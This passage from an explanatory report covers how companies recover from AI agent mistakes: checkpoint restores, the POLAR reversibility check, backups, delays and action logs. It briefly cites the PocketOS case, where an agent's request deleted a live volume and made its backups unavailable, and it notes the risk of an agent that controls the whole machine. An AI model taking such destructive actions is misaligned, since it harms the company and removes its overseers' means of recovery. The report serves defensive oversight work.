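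A reviewing model decides when to go back to an earlier checkpoint. It checks the agent's progress every four to eight steps and whenever the agent requests a return. It can reject the request if the only problem is a wrong belief that the memory already contradicts, because a restore wouldn't correct that. If it agrees, the program looks for the latest checkpoint without the obstacle, so the agent loses as little good work as possible.

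Yu and colleagues tested three models on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and general research questions. With their method, average success was 3 to 7 percentage points higher than with the best rival method. On the science tasks, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 76.8% of cases with the full method, 70.5% when it kept the lessons but never restored anything, and 69.4% when it restored but received no lessons.

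Those comparisons show that restoring and remembering work better together, but not how much dropping stale beliefs helps, because no version kept both the lessons and the stale beliefs. AgentRewind offers indirect evidence, since restoring the files but keeping the old context lowered success by 22 points compared with the full method. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that leftover observations and conclusions interfered with later decisions.

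Restoring a checkpoint does not reverse effects outside it, so the agent's context should still record them. Suppose the agent emails a customer at step 6 and the program then returns it to step 4. The restored context contains no trace of the email, so the agent may well send it again. To prevent this, the program should keep a separate list of emails, payments and other outside effects, and add it to the restored context with a note that they still stand.

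In the household and science simulations, Yu and colleagues could rebuild a checkpoint by restarting the simulator and repeating the earlier actions. On a live support desk, this could issue the earlier refunds again. AgentRewind avoids this by reading the earlier results from its log instead of rerunning the commands.

### Looking for a way back before acting

A company can also ask how it would undo an action before allowing it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a check that tries to assemble a recovery sequence for each proposed write. A person first writes down, for every tool, which other tool reverses it and how well. The check combines these rules with the current records and gives each recovery step a score:

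| How the action can be reversed | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool restores the earlier value exactly | w |
| Another tool restores it if a condition holds, such as a deadline | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool offsets it at some loss, such as a fee | w × (1 − loss) |
| Nothing reverses it | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Here w, at most 1, is the rule's author's confidence in the rule. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. Suppose the support agent tries to reserve a replacement teapot, and the company can cancel the reservation for a fee. With w at 0.95 and a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.855 and the reservation goes ahead. If the agent also tries to email the customer, the email scores 0, and so does the whole sequence.

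A proposed recovery sequence is more useful than a yes-or-no judgement because a reviewer can inspect it and notice, for example, that the cancellation deadline is tonight. But POLAR doesn't run the sequence, so it can't guarantee that the recovery would succeed.

POLAR had mixed results when it was used to block actions automatically. Kang and colleagues tested it with six mostly small models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The average score for completing tasks correctly rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the retail tasks, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had often blocked returns and exchanges, which are hard to reverse but may be what the customer asked for.

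Even the airline gains may have little to do with the recovery sequences. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues removed every rule except those for exact reversal. The airline tools had no such rules, so the check refused nearly every write. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with all the rules in place. For weak models that make many wrong changes, refusing almost every write may work about as well as the full check.

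A company can't judge whether an action is right by whether it can be undone. A correct refund is hard to take back, while an agent that wrongly closes a ticket can reopen it a second later. The recovery sequence therefore seems more useful as evidence on an approval screen than as a reason to block the action. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the user for consent, but their surviving records were too inconsistent for them to report how well it worked.

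### What a restore cannot reach

None of these methods can undo changes outside the systems they control. AgentRewind restores files in one folder and can't undo network requests or changes in outside services. Yu and colleagues point out that an agent also can't undo an email it has already sent. A payment to an outsider can be recovered only if the recipient agrees.

If an agent discloses a password, the company can change it, which stops further use but doesn't recover anything a thief has already copied. If the agent discloses a customer's home address, the company can't change it.

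For actions like these, a delay can help more than any undo. If the mail system holds outgoing messages for ten minutes, an employee or an automatic check can cancel a bad one before anybody reads it. Railway's 48-hour wait before deleting a volume works the same way. A delay helps only if somebody is likely to notice the mistake in time, and a customer waiting for a refund will object to a two-day delay.

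Undoing an agent's write can also erase changes that other people made later. Suppose the agent wrongly closes 40 tickets at 10 a.m. and an employee notices at 2 p.m. By then, staff have answered hundreds of other tickets and edited five of the 40. Restoring the 9 a.m. snapshot would erase everyone's work since then. Restoring only the 40 tickets would still erase the edits to those five. A safer program compares each ticket with the version the agent left, restores the 35 that still match, and gives the other five to a person. STRATUS avoids conflicts between its own agents by letting only one write at a time, but a company can't ask its customers and staff to stop work whenever an agent starts a task.

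Restoring an old state can also bring back something the company removed on purpose, such as a former employee's access. AgentRewind's snapshots leave out files that hold secrets, so a restore doesn't replace a new password with an old one.

Finally, a restore needs a surviving copy. In the PocketOS case, one request deleted the live volume and made its backups look unavailable too. AgentRewind keeps its snapshots outside the workspace, which protects them from an agent that empties its own folder, but not necessarily from one that controls the whole machine. For production data, the company should keep backups under a separate account whose credentials the agent can't obtain, preferably with a service that blocks their deletion until a fixed date.

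The company also has to keep backups long enough. A fault that begins at 5 p.m. on Friday and goes unnoticed until Monday morning will be in the backups from Friday, Saturday and Sunday nights. If the company keeps only three nightly copies, all of them will contain the fault. A fourth copy, from Thursday, would be clean but wouldn't include Friday's orders. Employees should also occasionally restore a backup to a test system, since a backup can fail without anyone noticing until they need it.

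### What to record when the agent acts

Recovery often fails because nobody saved the necessary information at the time. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep memories, permissions and unfinished tasks from one session to the next. It found much more research on storing and retrieving this information than on correcting or removing it, and calls rollback "the rarest capability". The survey isn't exhaustive, and it reflects researchers' priorities rather than what companies have built.

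Ding and colleagues argue that an agent's outside commitments must remain traceable to whatever stored information authorised them. Chang and Geng's list of what to save adds each action's inputs and results, its dependencies and the conditions for compensating it. For the refund, the surrounding program might write this entry:

```
Action:          refund_item(teapot), order 5521, ticket 8812
Before:          status "delivered", refunds $0
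After:           status "refunded", refunds $38
Outside effects: payment 70413; confirmation email 2290
Authorised by:   refund policy, version 12
Also relied on:  customer's message; memory note 31
To reverse:      ask the customer to repay; an employee must approve
Used later by:   stock report, 14 October
```

The "before" line lets the program restore the record, and the "after" line lets it check whether anybody has changed the record since. The program has to save the earlier value before making the change, because afterwards there may be no other copy. An employee needs the payment number to find the transaction in the payment company's system. If the stock report used the refund, the employee will have to correct the report too.

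Recording which notes the agent read matters most when one mistake has spread. Suppose note 31 is the stored rule from the earlier example, that customers in one region always qualify for a refund. Deleting it would stop further wrong refunds but would not reverse those the company had already paid. If every entry lists the notes the agent had read, an employee can search for note 31 and find each refund it may have influenced. Without that list, the employee would have to check every refund since the agent saved the note.
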